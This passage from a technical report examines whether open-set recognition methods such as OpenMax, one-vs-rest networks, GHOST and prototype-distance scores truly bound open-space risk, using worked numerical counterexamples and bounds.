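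A simpler rule does accept only a bounded region. It rejects an input whenever the outlier probability for the top class exceeds a cut-off below 1, so every accepted activation vector lies within a fixed distance of a class mean. Bendale and Boult considered this rule but thought the cut-off would be hard to set without knowing the unknown classes. The bound also requires a distance that grows in every direction, and they note that cosine distance does not have the compact abating property.

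Such a bound may not exclude fooling images. Bendale and Boult argue that an image built to pass OpenMax must score high for one class and also keep the relative scores of the other 999. This makes the image harder to construct, but a ReLU network with 1,000 activations still leaves the 149,528 free directions calculated above. Bendale and Boult hope that any image meeting all the constraints would also look like the class to a person. They expect the method to fail to reject some unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as another kind of shark.

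### Redefining open space by score

ReLU networks, like linear classifiers, are usually overconfident far from the data. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many polyhedra, so a straight path away from the data eventually stays in one of them. Every class score is then a linear function of the distance travelled, and the highest softmax probability usually tends to 1.

In their paper on one-vs-rest networks, Jang and Kim (2020) redefine open space. They give each known class its own small ReLU network, which takes features from a larger network as input and ends in a sigmoid. They observe that only a few older classifiers have scores that abate in every direction. Their own condition requires only that the score fall in one direction within each polyhedron.

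In this definition, the positive space is everything with a sigmoid output above a threshold δ. Open space is the part of the positive space where the output is more than r below that of every training example of the class, so it no longer depends directly on distance. The risk is the accepted volume of open space divided by the accepted volume of the positive space.

Their second theorem states that a high enough cut-off on the output reduces this risk to zero. This follows almost directly from the definition, because open space contains only outputs below a certain level, and the cut-off rejects them all.

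Jang and Kim's definition can assign zero risk to a classifier that accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, as the one-feature example from the start of the report shows. The dogs have values from 3 to 5 and the linear score is x − 2, so the lowest sigmoid output for a dog is 0.731. With r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, open space consists of outputs between 0.5 and 0.631, or values of x between 2 and about 2.54. A cut-off of 0.65 therefore has zero risk, but it accepts every value above about 2.62, including the unknown animal at 1,000. Under the 2019 definition, the same classifier has infinite risk.

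The redefined risk is useful in a different way because it penalises accepting inputs that score lower than all the training dogs, which may catch unknown animals close to the boundary. In tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, Jang and Kim's method did better than OpenMax and three other methods at higher levels of openness, although softmax-based methods were slightly ahead at the two lowest. Those results do not depend on the theorem, which cannot rule out accepting inputs far from the data.

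### Claims about open-space risk in recent work

Some recent papers use "open-space risk" in a different sense from the original. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) describes it as a fraction of space but then treats a greater risk as a higher probability that a sample comes from an unknown class. The risk is a property of the classifier, so it is the same for every plankton image. A sample's distance from the training data, which is a different quantity, could be evidence that its class is unknown.

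Other papers speak of "reducing" the risk, which is a weaker claim than bounding it. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) uses the word for OpenMax and for DOC, a network with a separate sigmoid output and threshold for each known class. DOC may well accept less space than a softmax classifier that never rejects. But if each output applies a sigmoid to a linear score of the final features, the region accepted for each class is a half-space, which is unbounded.

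A method can also reject a bounded region instead of accepting one. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* describes its training as managing open-space risk. At test time, its method accepts an input as known if the input's features are more than a threshold distance from the average features of a sample of unknown inputs. It therefore accepts everything outside a ball, and the accepted share of a growing region tends to 1, compared with about one half for a linear SVM.

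The method still separated known from unknown inputs well. On CIFAR-10, the probability that a random known image ranked above a random unknown one was 0.975, compared with 0.748 for a plain classifier that used its highest score. But the method, unlike the plain classifier, was trained on half of the unknown classes.

A more formal claim appears in the work of Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, whose co-authors include Boult. GHOST models each feature of each known class with a Gaussian and measures how far an input deviates from the predicted class:

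s = Σ_d |φ_d − μ_d| / σ_d,

where φ_d is the input's d-th feature and μ_d and σ_d are the class's mean and standard deviation for that feature. GHOST divides the class's score before softmax, called the logit, by s and rejects the input if the result is below a threshold. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this "consistent with formal open-set theory", reasoning that a score that falls with distance from the class mean gives a provably open-set method.

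Falling with distance is not enough if the score levels off above the threshold. The logit is linear in the features, so it can grow as fast as s. Suppose the dogs' mean has a logit of 4, and one feature has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving t units from the mean along that feature gives

(4 + t) / (t/0.5) = 0.5 + 2/t.

The score falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it, so a threshold of 0.4 accepts inputs at any distance, as long as "dog" remains the predicted class. A threshold of 0.6 accepts inputs up to 20 units away.

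Let M be the largest value of σ_d|w_d| over all features and classes, where w_d is the feature's weight in the logit. The GHOST score is at most M + ℓ/s, where ℓ is the logit at the class mean. Any threshold above M therefore bounds the region, but may be too strict to be useful. With 1,000 Gaussian features, s is about 800 for a typical dog. If that dog's logit is 16, its GHOST score is 0.02. A single feature with a weight of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5 makes M at least 0.025, so a threshold above M would reject the dog.

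A genuine proof is available for another kind of score. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, study classifiers that assign each known class a fixed point, or prototype, in the feature space. The score U is the distance to the nearest prototype divided by the average distance to the others, and the classifier accepts an input if U is at most θ. If r is the distance to the nearest prototype and A is that prototype's average distance from the others, the triangle inequality limits r much as it did for the distance-ratio classifier. Every accepted feature vector satisfies

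r ≤ θA/(1 − θ).

The region is bounded and includes its boundary for any θ between 0 and 1, whatever network produces the features. But the network could map every raccoon to the dog prototype, where U is zero, so the classifier would accept them all.

To bound the share of unknown inputs accepted, Sharma and Mourya need an assumption about where those inputs land. One version scales all features to the same length and assumes that the directions of unknown features are spread almost evenly over the sphere. For prototypes of equal length that sum to zero, with C classes and d features, the share is at most

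C exp(−(d − 1)t²/2) + Cδ, where t = (1 − θ²)/(1 + θ²/(C − 1)).

δ limits how far the probability of any spherical cap (the part of the sphere within some angle of a chosen direction) can differ from its value under a uniform distribution. With 10 classes, 50 features, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.00002. If δ is 0.05, the bound rises to about 0.5, and adding features cannot bring it below that.

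Sharma and Mourya warn that δ may be large, because learned features can concentrate in a few directions, including those of the prototypes. In their experiments on small photographs and medical images, the raw ratio score usually did worse than scores based on nearest neighbours or logits.
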